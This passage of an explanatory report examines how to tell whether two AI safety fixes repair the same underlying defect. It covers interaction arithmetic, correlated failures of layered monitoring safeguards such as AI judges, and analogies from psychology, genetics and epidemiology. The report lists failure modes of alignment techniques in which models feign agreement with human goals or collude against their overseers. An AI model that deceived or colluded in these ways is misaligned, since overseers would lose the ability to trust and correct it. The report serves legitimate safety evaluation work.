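# How to tell whether several AI safety fixes address the same underlying defect

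## The question, and why the answer matters

Developers have many ways to make an AI model misbehave less often, such as training it on better examples, altering the numbers inside it, rewriting its instructions, or adding a second system to catch bad outputs. When a developer applies two such changes together, the combined improvement can fall well short of the sum of the separate improvements. One possible explanation is that both changes repair the same underlying fault, so the second has little left to repair. There are other explanations, and telling them apart takes a planned experiment and careful arithmetic. Medicine and engineering have the same problem with drugs and machine settings, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

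### Two fixes that do not add up

Suppose a model agrees with a user's factual error on 40% of test prompts. Used alone, extra training (fix A) lowers the failure rate to 20%, and a new line in the model's instructions (fix B) lowers it to 24%. With both fixes, the model still fails on 19%.

| | Without fix B | With fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Without fix A | 40% | 24% |
| With fix A | 20% | 19% |

Fix A alone lowers a 40% failure rate by 20 percentage points, and fix B alone lowers it by 16. Together they lower it by 21 points, so a developer who already has fix A gains only one more point by adding fix B. If the gains added, the two fixes would lower the rate by 36 points, to 4%.

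An *intervention*, or *fix*, is any change made to a model's training, weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), activations (the numbers it computes while handling a prompt) or prompts in order to reduce a failure. Removing a flaw from an interpretability method (a way of working out what goes on inside a model) also counts. The *failure rate* is the share of test cases on which the unwanted behaviour occurs. A *defect* is the feature of the model, its training or the method that produces the failure. The table above lists four failure rates and no defects, so any claim about defects based on it is an inference.

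The *main effect* of a fix is the change it makes, averaged over the presence and absence of the other fix. Fix A lowers the failure rate by 20 points when B is absent and by 5 when B is present, so its main effect is a drop of 12.5 points. For fix B, the two drops are 16 and 1, so its main effect is a drop of 8.5 points. These averages can mislead, because no model in the table improves by 12.5 points when it receives fix A. The same problem arises in clinical trials, such as one that gave women with chronic vulvar pain an oral drug, a topical drug, both or neither. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* points out that comparing everyone on the oral drug with everyone off it assumes the drug works equally well with and without the topical treatment.

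The *interaction* is the amount by which one fix's effect changes when the other is present. Fix B changes the failure rate by 19 − 20 = −1 point with A in place, and by 24 − 40 = −16 points without it. The interaction is the difference between those two differences:

(19 − 20) − (24 − 40) = 19 − 20 − 24 + 40 = +15

Starting from fix A instead gives the same result. The plus sign means that 15 more points of failure remain than if the two gains had simply added. Statisticians call such gains *sub-additive*; a combined gain larger than the sum would be *super-additive*. Not all papers scale this number the same way, so a reader comparing interactions across papers has to check the divisor. The course notes *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs* divide the contrast by two, which would turn +15 into +7.5, and the matching coefficient in their regression equation is half of that, 3.75. The figure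 also depends on measuring gains in percentage points, a choice that needs to be justified.

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see what it contributes. Removing fix B from the model with both fixes raises the failure rate from 19% to 20%, which suggests that B contributes one percentage point. Testing B alone on the original model would show that it lowers the failure rate by 16 points. Both results are correct, but readers who see only one would judge B's effect very differently from readers who see only the other.

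### Same defect or same failures

Several causal arrangements besides a shared defect can produce the same four numbers, so the +15 does not prove that A and B repair one defect. It is also easy to confuse whether two fixes repair the same defect with whether two safeguards fail under the same conditions. The first question is about how the fixes achieve their gains, while the second is about which cases get past the safeguards and can be answered by counting, without knowing how either safeguard works.

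If two fixes repair the same defect, there is reason to expect them to leave the same failures. Suppose one defect causes half of a model's failures, and fixes A and B both work by repairing it. Neither fix affects the other half, so the same prompts keep failing whichever fix the developer picks.

The reverse inference is not safe. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layered checks on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as deleting files or changing a database. The test set held 560 proposed actions that a check should block. Some of the checks were "judges", language models that read the action and give a verdict. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action about 1.1% of the time (10.5% of 10.5%), but they both missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% by itself.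 The rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The 1.3% represents only seven actions, so the close match may be partly luck, but the contrast with the pair of judges is large.

Two language models may miss the same actions because those cases are hard, rather than because the models share a flaw. Similarly, two students who use quite different methods will both tend to fail the hardest question in an exam. Yang estimated that difficulty alone accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' joint failure, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted a miss. The remainder could not count as evidence of a shared mechanism either. For a different set of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that allowing for the difficulty of each case removed 71% of the association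 between failures, averaged over fifteen pairs.

How two systems fail tells us a little more than whether they fail. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A question's difficulty alone does not explain why models agree on a particular wrong option, but one especially attractive wrong option can, so the finding does not show that the models share a defect. Either way, a developer who wants a second opinion may not gain much by using another company's model as the second judge.

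Two fixes can also repair the same defect but fail on different cases. For example, a model might have learned to prefer agreeable answers, with one fix suppressing this tendency in English and another suppressing it in French. The prompts that still fail after the English fix would be mostly French, and vice versa, so the combined gain would be nearly the sum of the two separate gains.

The 19% in the invented table is the failure rate of a new model trained with both A and B. It is not the share of prompts on which A alone and B alone both failed, and the two figures can differ. If A and B were separate checks placed around a model, their joint failure rate would be that overlap, because a bad output gets through only when both checks miss it.

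### How much protection a second safeguard gives

The practical importance of the answer is clearest when developers rely on several safeguards at once. This strategy is called *defence in depth*, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says AI developers adopt it because every individual technique has limits. It is usually pictured as a stack of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a condition under which it fails, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. In the report's version, the slices are training methods that limit bad behaviour, filters that developers add when they build a product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb harm.

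How much protection a stack of safeguards gives depends heavily on whether they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still one in ten. The other nine then add nothing, and a single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would be ten times safer than the whole stack.

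Real safeguards fall somewhere between. For two safeguards that each fail with probability *p*, and whose failures have correlation *ρ* (0 for independent failures, 1 for failures that always coincide), the chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. The two judges in Yang's test had a correlation of about 0.43 by this formula. Even at 0.5, the second safeguard removes nearly half of the risk that the first one leaves. Correlated safeguards can therefore still be worth stacking, but multiplying their failure rates understates the risk that both fail.

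Correlation also affects which research deserves funding. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique whose failures differ from those of existing techniques over one that fails less often but in the same places. In a small example from Yang, an upgrade to the rule layer cut that layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (under a stricter definition of a miss than the one above). But when combined with any three of the four AI judges, the upgraded rules let through exactly the same actions as the old rules, because the judges already caught the actions that the upgrade newly caught.

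### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, to see which ones share failure modes. They define a *failure mode* as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Three AI safety methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces many of those ratings with ratings by another AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong training has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model. Other methods include AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds patterns of internal activity that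 correspond to concepts such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and a new model learns from the combined result.

The seven failure modes are:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, in money or in lost performance.
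- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models begin early in training to feign agreement with human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
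- **Generalisation:** a model carries the lessons of its alignment training into new situations in a dangerous way.

In the table below, which follows the one by Dung and Mai, "yes" means that a technique is open to the failure mode.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
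| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of them. RLHF lacks the sixth, collusion, only because its ratings come from people, so there is no second AI to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process all three techniques share and to their shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. They conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, since they share only one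 failure mode in the table, generalisation.

Dung and Mai's analysis rests on argument, with no experiments, and they call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" means that a condition could defeat a technique. It gives no estimate of how likely the condition is, or of how often two techniques would fail together if it held, so these marks can't be used in the formula above to calculate a probability.

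The table and the text also disagree in places. The table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. This discrepancy affects the paper's advice, because they recommend iterated amplification partly for its low number of failure modes, and by the text's account it has four instead of two. The text counts capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table leaves this unclear. The closing discussion gives deception as the only failure mode of representation engineering, but the table and the earlier text also include generalisation. The main finding does not depend on these discrepancies, because the table and the text agree on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training.

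Even a perfect version of the table would show only shared failures. It could not show whether RLHF and RLAIF improve a model by repairing the same defect, which matters to anyone who wants to know what researchers have learned. Suppose ten papers each report a fix that removes between 16 and 20 points of failure from the invented model. The ten gains cannot all add up, because the model has only 40 points to lose. Researchers may have found ten separate defects that contribute to the same failures, or one defect and ten ways to repair it. In the second case, the field has made one discovery about why the model fails, and an eleventh fix of the same kind would not reduce the remaining failures.

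## What different causal arrangements predict

Each possible explanation implies a failure rate for the model with both fixes. A developer who calculates those rates beforehand can see which explanations fit the 19% in the invented table.

Suppose the unmodified model fails 40 of 100 test prompts. Fix A alone cures 20 of the failing prompts, and fix B alone cures 16. Assume for now that a fix either cures a failing prompt or leaves it failing, and that neither fix makes the model fail a prompt it would otherwise pass. The causal arrangements differ in how much the two sets of cured prompts overlap and in whether some prompts need both fixes.

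### Separate causes, random shares and nested cures

If every failure has exactly one cause, and the two fixes remove different causes, the lists do not overlap. For example, the model might agree with some errors because its training rewarded agreement, and with others because it does not check the fact before answering. Extra training could remove the habit of agreeing, and the new instruction could make the model check. Together the fixes cure 20 + 16 = 36 prompts, and 4% of prompts still fail.

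A different prediction follows if each fix removes a random share of whatever failures remain. Fix A cures half of the 40 failures and fix B cures 40% of them. Applied after A, fix B cures 40% of the remaining 20, which is 8 prompts, so the pair leaves

40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12

Here the two fixes are independent, so knowing that A cures a prompt doesn't help the developer predict whether B would. They still cure 8 of the same prompts by chance, so the combined gain is 8 points less than the sum of their separate gains. Some shortfall is therefore normal for unrelated fixes that each remove a large share of the failures.

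If A also cures every failure that B cures, adding B to A changes nothing and 20% remain. A single shared defect would produce this result if it caused 20 of the failures, A repaired it completely, and B repaired it well enough to cure 16 of them.

The observed 19% is one percentage point from the prediction for nested causes, seven from that for random shares and fifteen from that for separate causes. The predictions are this far apart only because A and B are both strong. Two fixes that each lowered the rate from 40% to 36% would together leave 32% if their causes were separate, 32.4% if each removed a random share of cases, and 36% if both removed the same cases. A test of ordinary size could not distinguish 32% from 32.4%, and a few hundred prompts would make it hard to distinguish even 36% from either.

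### When either of two defects is enough

Two defects can each be sufficient to cause the same failure, and many prompts may trigger both. Repairing only one defect then does little, because the other still produces the failure. Suppose 40 of 100 prompts fail. Of these, 30 trigger both defects, 2 trigger only the defect that fix A repairs, 3 trigger only the defect that fix B repairs, and 5 fail for other reasons. Fix A alone corrects 2 prompts, leaving a failure rate of 38%. Fix B alone corrects 3, leaving 37%. Both fixes together correct 35, leaving 5%.

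The separate gains sum to 5 points and the combined gain is 35, so the interaction is 5 − 37 − 38 + 40 = −30. This is the worst arrangement to miss, because a developer who tested the fixes one at a time would probably discard both.

### When a failure needs two defects at once

In the reverse arrangement, a failure occurs only when two different defects are both present. For example, the model might agree with a user's error only if it picks up the user's belief from the prompt and also prefers agreeing to being accurate. Suppose 20 of the 40 failures arise this way and the other 20 have unrelated causes. A fix that stops the model from picking up the user's belief prevents the first 20 failures, and so does a fix that removes the preference for agreeing. Applying both prevents no more, so the failure rate is 40% with neither fix and 20% with either one or both.

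One shared defect with two complete repairs produces exactly the same four rates, so a larger test would not distinguish the two arrangements. If one of the repairs were less thorough and left 24% when used alone, both arrangements would predict 40%, 20%, 24% and 20%.

Full overlap is therefore good evidence that two fixes act on the same causal chain, a set of conditions that must all hold for the failure to occur. Overlap alone does not establish that they act on the same defect, because they may break the chain at different links. A developer who only wants fewer failures can ignore this difference, because another fix anywhere on the chain will not help.

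### Stages of thought

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to divide thinking into parts by timing people's answers. Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factor method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). It models reaction time as the sum of the times taken by a series of mental stages. An experimenter varies two features of the task, called factors. If each factor lengthens a different stage, the two delays add. If the delays do not add, the experimenter infers that both factors affect a common stage.

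*Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects in the Vocal Stroop* describes an experiment by Sternberg in which people saw a set of digits and then judged whether another digit had been in the set. They responded more slowly when that digit was harder to read and when the set was longer, and when both were true, the two delays added together. Sternberg concluded that the two factors affect separate stages of processing.

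*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) illustrates an interaction with an experiment on sleep loss. Sleep deprivation substantially changed how much a poor-quality stimulus delayed responses, but hardly changed how much an unfamiliar pairing of stimuli with responses delayed them. On the additive-factor interpretation, sleep loss affects the stage that identifies the stimulus but not the stage that chooses the response. Participants failed to respond on about one trial in ten, averaged across the rested and sleep-deprived conditions, and those omissions followed nearly the same pattern.

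Omissions obey a different rule from delays. If a response occurs only when every stage works, and the stages fail independently, the chance of a response is the product of the stages' separate chances of working. Factors that affect different stages should then multiply the success rate. The same rule is useful for the invented model. Its success rate is 60% with no fix, 80% with A and 76% with B, so two fixes that repaired two independent stages should together give

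80 × 76 / 60 = 101.3%

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so A and B cannot be repairing independent stages that must both work, whatever the pair achieves. For the model with two sufficient defects, the rule predicts a success rate of 62 × 63 / 60, or about 65%, but the actual rate is 95%. The combined gain is so large because the two defects affect the same prompts more often than independent defects would.

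Sternberg was explicit that such an experiment tests two assumptions at once: that the factors affect different processes, and that the contributions of those processes combine by the assumed rule. If the prediction fails, either assumption could be wrong. Similarly, if two fixes together improve results by less than the sum of their separate gains, the fixes may not have separate causes, or it may be wrong to expect their gains to add. The developer has to decide which assumption to give up.

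### Why an interaction is weaker evidence than it looks

In the original method, separate stages in series imply additive delays. Schweickert, Fisher and Goldstein (2010) write in *Additive Factors and Stages of Mental Processes in Task Networks* that the reverse inferences, from additive delays to different stages and from an interaction to a common stage, are plausible but do not follow from the assumptions.

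Their paper deals with tasks in which some processes run side by side, where two factors can interact without affecting a common stage. If two processes start together and last 300 milliseconds each, and the response has to wait for both, then slowing either one by 50 milliseconds delays the response by 50 milliseconds. Slowing both by 50 milliseconds causes the same delay, so the two effects overlap completely even though the factors act on different processes.

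A third process can determine whether two factors interact. Suppose a response requires two 200-millisecond processes that run one after the other, and a third that runs alongside them. If the third lasts 300 milliseconds, it does not delay the response, so slowing each of the other two by 50 milliseconds adds 100 in total. If it lasts 450 milliseconds, slowing either of the other two by 50 has no effect, but slowing both adds 50. The two factors and the processes they act on are the same in both cases, so whether the delays add depends on the duration of the third process, which the experimenter did not manipulate.

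The other half of the method, which infers separate stages from additive effects, led to a direct dispute. Stafford and Gurney started from an experiment on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may name a different colour. Paler ink and a conflicting word each slowed people down, and the two delays added. Stafford and Gurney then built versions of a standard computer model of the task, with and without separate stages. As idiolect's *It isn’t simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012) reports, both kinds of model could produce either additive or non-additive results without a change in their architecture. Stafford and Gurney concluded that inferring stages from additivity is a mistake.

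Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that additivity supports the hypothesis of separate stages, as any successful prediction supports a theory, but does not imply it. He also disputed the simulation. If the effects were additive, a conflicting word would have added the same delay, compared with a neutral one, at all five strengths of colour. In the one-stage model, the delays were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 (in arbitrary units). The model also required pale ink to slow word reading as much as colour naming, which he thought implausible. Other models without stages do produce additive delays, but he argued that all of them so far contain distinct processes that the factors influence separately.

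Sternberg has the stronger argument about that simulation, but he defends only the inference from additivity to separate processes. His reply doesn't make it any safer to infer a common cause from an interaction, which is what someone would want to do after finding that two fixes together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, went further than Stafford and Gurney. He argued that with only one measure, a single process can produce additive effects, an interaction, or even effects that reverse direction, because nobody knows how the factors map onto the process or how the process maps onto the measure.

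His argument implies that the gains from two fixes can add up even when both act on the same defect. Suppose the invented model has one defect with a strength of 10 units, and the 40 failing prompts differ in how strong the defect must be to make them fail, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 10. Fix A weakens the defect by 5 units and fix B by 4. With A alone, the strength is 5 and 20 prompts still fail. With B alone, it is 6 and 24 still fail. With both, it is 1 and 4 still fail. Together the fixes repair 36 prompts, the sum of the 20 and 16 they repair separately, just as they would if there were two separate causes. A shared defect produces a shortfall when one fix removes almost all of it and leaves little for the other to do, but two partial fixes may produce none.

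### Double mutants

For decades, geneticists have studied combined effects by deleting genes one at a time and in pairs. The same logic applies to AI fixes if we treat the unwanted behaviour as the counterpart of a cell's healthy function. A fix removes something the behaviour needs in order to occur, just as a gene deletion removes something the cell needs in order to function.

*Epistasis*, in the narrow sense, means that a mutation in one gene masks the effect of a mutation in another. *A tale of two serines* gives the usual interpretations for radiation-sensitive yeast mutants. If the double mutant is no more sensitive than the more sensitive single mutant, the two genes probably act in the same pathway. If it is much more sensitive than either single mutant, they probably deal with the same damage through independent pathways. If its sensitivity is the sum of the single mutants' sensitivities,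 one interpretation is that the genes deal with different kinds of damage. These three cases correspond, in order, to nested cures, two sufficient defects and separate causes.

*Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* (Signon, 2017) includes an example of two pathways that cover for each other. At the highest dose of hydroxyurea, a drug that slows DNA copying, deleting either the *CLB2* or *MUS81* gene slowed growth a little but did not kill the cells. If the genes worked independently, deleting both should have cut the number of surviving colonies tenfold at most, but it cut the number at least a thousandfold. Signon took this to mean that the genes act on the same structures in parallel, but noted that such a result does not rule out their also acting in one pathway.

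*A tale of two serines* predicts that the effects of unrelated genes add, while Signon predicts that they multiply, so that a 20-fold effect and a 10-fold effect make a 200-fold one. A label such as "same pathway" depends on which rule fits best, which yeast researchers have measured.

A third rule appears in *EFN-4/Ephrin converges with SAX-3/Robo, UNC-6/Netrin, and Heparan Sulfate Proteoglycan signaling*, a study of cell migration in worms. If mutations in two genes affect proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the animals, the expected proportion for the double mutant is

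*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂

This is the random-share arrangement again. Fix A cures 0.5 of the failures and fix B cures 0.4, so the pair should cure 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7 of them and leave 12 of the 40. The worm researchers read a significant excess over the prediction as a sign of parallel pathways. If the result does not differ significantly from the prediction, they conclude only that the genes may act in one pathway or in unrelated ones. That caution is right for weak effects. For example, when each mutation alone affects 5% of animals, a sample of 300 double mutants should include about 29 affected animals if the genes are unrelated, and 15 if one mutation masks the other completely.

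Even complete masking doesn't show whether there is one defect or two. In a computer model of flower development, *Topological Structure of Epigenetic Forests in Flower Morphogenesis* found that removing the gene *PI* had the same observable effect as removing both *PI* and *AP3*. In the model, certain flower organs can form only if both genes are active, so once *PI* is gone, losing *AP3* as well makes no difference. The double mutant therefore looks the same as it would if the two genes were one.

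Geneticists also use masking to work out the order of genes in a pathway, and there the hidden assumptions are well understood. Avery and Wasserman derived rules for doing this by assuming that each gene, and the external signal the pathway responds to, is either fully on or fully off. Under one rule, if two deletions affect the trait in the same signal state and one masks the other, the masked gene is downstream and the upstream gene activates it. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* (Phenix, Morin and colleagues, 2011) showed that this rule applies only if the upstream gene also influences the trait by some other route. In a simple chain, deleting either gene or both has the same effect, so the measurements cannot show which gene comes first.

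Phenix and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by measuring every combination of deletions with and without the signal, which makes eight conditions instead of four. Subtracting one set of measurements from the other cancels effects unrelated to the signal. A developer could do something similar by testing the same four models on prompts in which the user states a wrong belief and on matched prompts in which the user states none.

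### Sufficient causes

Epidemiology has the most exact account of what an interaction proves. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman described a disease as the result of *sufficient causes*, which are sets of conditions that together guarantee the disease. The same disease can have several sufficient causes. Epidemiologists often draw each one as a pie, with its conditions as slices. The disease occurs once any pie is complete, and removing any one slice leaves that pie incomplete.

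Two causes that do harm only in combination can still be different defects, as phenylketonuria shows. Children with this disorder inherit an inability to break down phenylalanine, a component of most protein. Untreated, they suffer brain damage, but only because an ordinary diet contains phenylalanine. A special diet started early prevents most of the damage, and a working copy of the gene would have prevented it too. Repairing the gene would therefore give a child already on the diet little further protection, even though the faulty gene and the ordinary diet are separate problems.

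In papers from 2007 and 2008, Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins gave conditions under which data prove that two causes sometimes belong to the same pie. These conditions test for individuals who have the disease when both causes are present but would not have it if either were absent. In the invented example, the two causes are the absence of fix A and the absence of fix B, and the individuals are prompts that either fix alone would cure.

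The stricter condition uses three of the four failure rates:

(neither fix) − (A alone) − (B alone) > 0

Every prompt that the unmodified model fails either still fails under A alone or B alone, or can be cured by either fix. So if the unmodified model has more failures than A alone and B alone have combined, the difference is the minimum number of prompts that either fix can cure. For the invented model, the difference is 40 − 20 − 24 = −4, so the comparison is inconclusive. If A had left 10% of prompts failing and B 12%, the difference would have been +18, and the developer would have known, without testing the two fixes together, that either one could cure at least 18 prompts in 100.

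If neither fix ever makes a prompt fail, a weaker condition is enough:

(neither fix) − (A alone) − (B alone) + (both) > 0

The left side is the interaction from the start of the report, which here is 40 − 20 − 24 + 19 = +15. Under the no-harm assumption, it equals the number of prompts that each fix cures on its own, minus the number that only the pair cures. Adding B to A cures only one more prompt, so at most one prompt needs both fixes. Each fix can therefore cure the same 15 or 16 prompts in 100 on its own, which means that A cures at least 15 of the 16 prompts that B cures.

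This is a stronger result than "the gains do not add", and it depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose A and B cure 20 and 16 different prompts, but the new instruction interferes with the retraining and makes the model fail 15 prompts it would otherwise pass. The failure rate with both fixes is then 4 + 15 = 19%. All four failure rates match the invented table, even though the fixes have no cures in common. Such interference is quite plausible in a language model, where one change can alter how the model responds to another.

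If the assumption holds, the two fixes break up the same combination of conditions that together cause the failure. They may remove the same condition or different ones, and we can't tell which from the four rates.

### Observations that separate the look-alikes

To find out whether two fixes remove the same slice, a developer needs to measure the slices separately. Sternberg called a measurement that reflects only one process a *pure measure*, and illustrated the idea with rats that pressed a lever for food. Food became available either 20 or 40 seconds after a signal, and on either 20% or 80% of trials. With the later food time, the rats' pressing peaked 20 seconds later, at almost the same rate. More frequent food raised the peak rate by 42 presses a minute and shifted its timing by only about a second. Each factor changed one measure and barely affected the other, which is good evidence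 that separate processes control when a rat presses and how fast.

For the invented model, one test could ask it directly what the user believes, and another could state the user's belief and check whether the model still prefers to agree. If A changes only the second result and B only the first, the fixes act on different steps in the causal chain. If both change only the second, a shared defect becomes much more likely. Both conclusions depend on convincing evidence that a fix leaves one result unchanged, and Sternberg warned against inferring that a factor has no influence just because the data are too noisy to reveal one.

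Two measures can also rule out a single defect of varying strength. Henson's argument requires only that each measure rise or fall steadily with the strength of the process. On the original test, A leaves fewer failures than B (20% against 24%), so the defect would have to be weaker under A. If a second test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and the rate is 30% with no fix, 15% with A and 10% with B, the defect would have to be weaker under B. It cannot be both weaker and stronger under A than under B, so at least one of the fixes must be changing something else.

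When two fixes each help little alone but produce a large gain together, increasing the strength of one can help show whether they address the same defect. This pattern can arise from two defects that are each sufficient to cause the failure, or from a single defect that must fall below some threshold before the failures stop, if neither fix weakens it enough alone. If there is a single defect, a stronger version of fix A would produce the same gain as both fixes together. If there are two, no amount of A will stop the failures on prompts where B's defect is also sufficient to cause them.

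The table lists the five arrangements together with the two variants that imitate them. All rates are percentages of test prompts.

| Arrangement | Neither fix | A | B | Both | Interaction | Observation that would separate it from its look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 40 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 0 | A and B, used alone, cure different prompts |
| One defect, two partial repairs | 40 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 0 | B's cures lie within A's, although the gains add |
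| Random shares | 40 | 20 | 24 | 12 | +8 | Common cures occur at the chance rate within every kind of prompt; a partly shared defect would concentrate them in some kinds |
| One shared defect, nested cures | 40 | 20 | 24 | 20 | +16 | Both fixes change the same pure measure |
| Two defects, both necessary | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | +20 | Each fix changes a different pure measure |
| Two defects, either sufficient | 40 | 38 | 37 | 5 | −30 | A stronger dose of one fix does not replace the other |
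| Separate causes with interference | 40 | 20 | 24 | 19 | +15 | Some prompts pass with one fix and fail with both |

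## Choosing the scale on which gains should add

In the table of causal arrangements, two fixes that each remove a random share of the failures have an interaction of +8, although neither affects how the other works. The +8 comes from measuring gains in percentage points. A developer who measured gains as proportions would expect the 12% failure rate that remains with both fixes, and would report no interaction.

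Whether two fixes interact depends on the *combination rule* used to predict the joint result of unrelated fixes. Choosing a rule means choosing a scale on which gains should add. Multiplying failure rates is the same as adding their logarithms, so the proportional rule, which geneticists call the product rule, is additive on a log scale. Another common scale is *log-odds*, the logarithm of failures divided by successes. With no fix, the odds of failure are 40/60, or 0.667. Fix A multiplies them by 0.375 and fix B by 0.474, so if they are unrelated, the pair should leave odds of 0.118, which is a failure rate of 10.6%.

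| Rule | Predicted rate with both fixes | If the pair leaves 12% | If the pair leaves 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add in percentage points | 4% | 8 points above prediction | 15 points above |
| Gains add in log-odds | 10.6% | odds 1.15 times the prediction | odds 1.98 times |
| Gains add in the log of the rate (product rule) | 12% | no interaction | rate 1.58 times the prediction |
| The pair does as well as the better fix (minimum rule) | 20% | 8 points below prediction | 1 point below |

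The observed 19% is a shortfall under each of the first three rules, so the choice among them changes only its size. At 12%, whether there is a shortfall depends on which of the three is used.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h shortens a 100-kilometre drive by 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h shortens it by about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, but the first saves about twice as much time. Either km/h or minutes is a valid unit for measuring the gain.

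### Which rule suits which outcome

Percentage points are the right unit for a developer who wants to know how many bad answers users will see, because each failure counts once. A test of whether fixes share a cause needs a rule for how the gains from unrelated fixes would combine. Those gains add in percentage points when the fixes remove separate causes, and they follow the product rule when each fix removes a random share of the failures.

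The product rule's prediction also depends on whether the developer multiplies failure rates or success rates. Multiplying failure rates predicts 12% for the invented pair, while multiplying success rates gave the impossible 101.3% in the discussion of stages. Log-odds give the same prediction either way. When failures are rare, log-odds nearly agree with the product rule for failure rates. If the failure rate is 4% with neither fix, and 2% and 2.4% with each fix alone, log-odds predict 1.19% for both fixes together and the product rule predicts 1.20%.

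A language model's *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, so adding drops in loss corresponds to multiplying probabilities. But text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero. Suppose the loss is 3.0, of which 2.0 is unavoidable, and two fixes used separately lower it to 2.6 and 2.7. If the drops add, the two fixes together will lower it to 2.3. If each fix instead removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss, here 40% and 30%, then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of it remains and the loss will be 2.42. A developer who doesn't know how much of the loss is unavoidable could easily expect 2.3, measure 2.42, and wrongly conclude that the fixes address the same defect.

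Choosing a scale is even harder for scores from a judge who rates answers from 1 to 10. Nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 represents as much improvement as the step from 8 to 9, so only the order of the scores is safe to use. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists categorical outcomes and bounded scales among the cases where an interaction can appear or disappear depending on how the outcome is scaled.

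A developer should write the rule down before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards can produce almost any conclusion. If the pair left 12%, someone hoping to show a shared cause could measure in points and report an 8-point shortfall, while someone selling fix B as an independent safeguard could use the product rule and report none. Pharmacologists have had this problem for decades. At a 1992 meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, they agreed that anyone claiming two drugs reinforce each other should name the rule behind the claim. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) report in *What is synergy?* that researchers have still tended to favour whichever rule predicts the weaker combined effect, since that makes reinforcement easier to find. Naming the rule lets readers see which one was used, but researchers can still choose it after seeing the results.

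### How yeast geneticists tested their rule

Yeast geneticists have chosen their rule by measurement. A yeast cell has thousands of genes, many with specialised functions, so two genes picked at random probably have little to do with each other. The best rule is therefore the one that correctly predicts the combined effect of a typical pair.

*The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) applied this test to data from over 20 million yeast strains with one or two mutations. It expressed each strain's growth as a percentage of unmutated yeast's growth and compared three rules for predicting a double mutant's growth from that of the two single mutants. The product rule multiplies the single mutants' growth rates, the additive rule adds their losses, and the minimum rule uses the growth rate of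 the slower single mutant.

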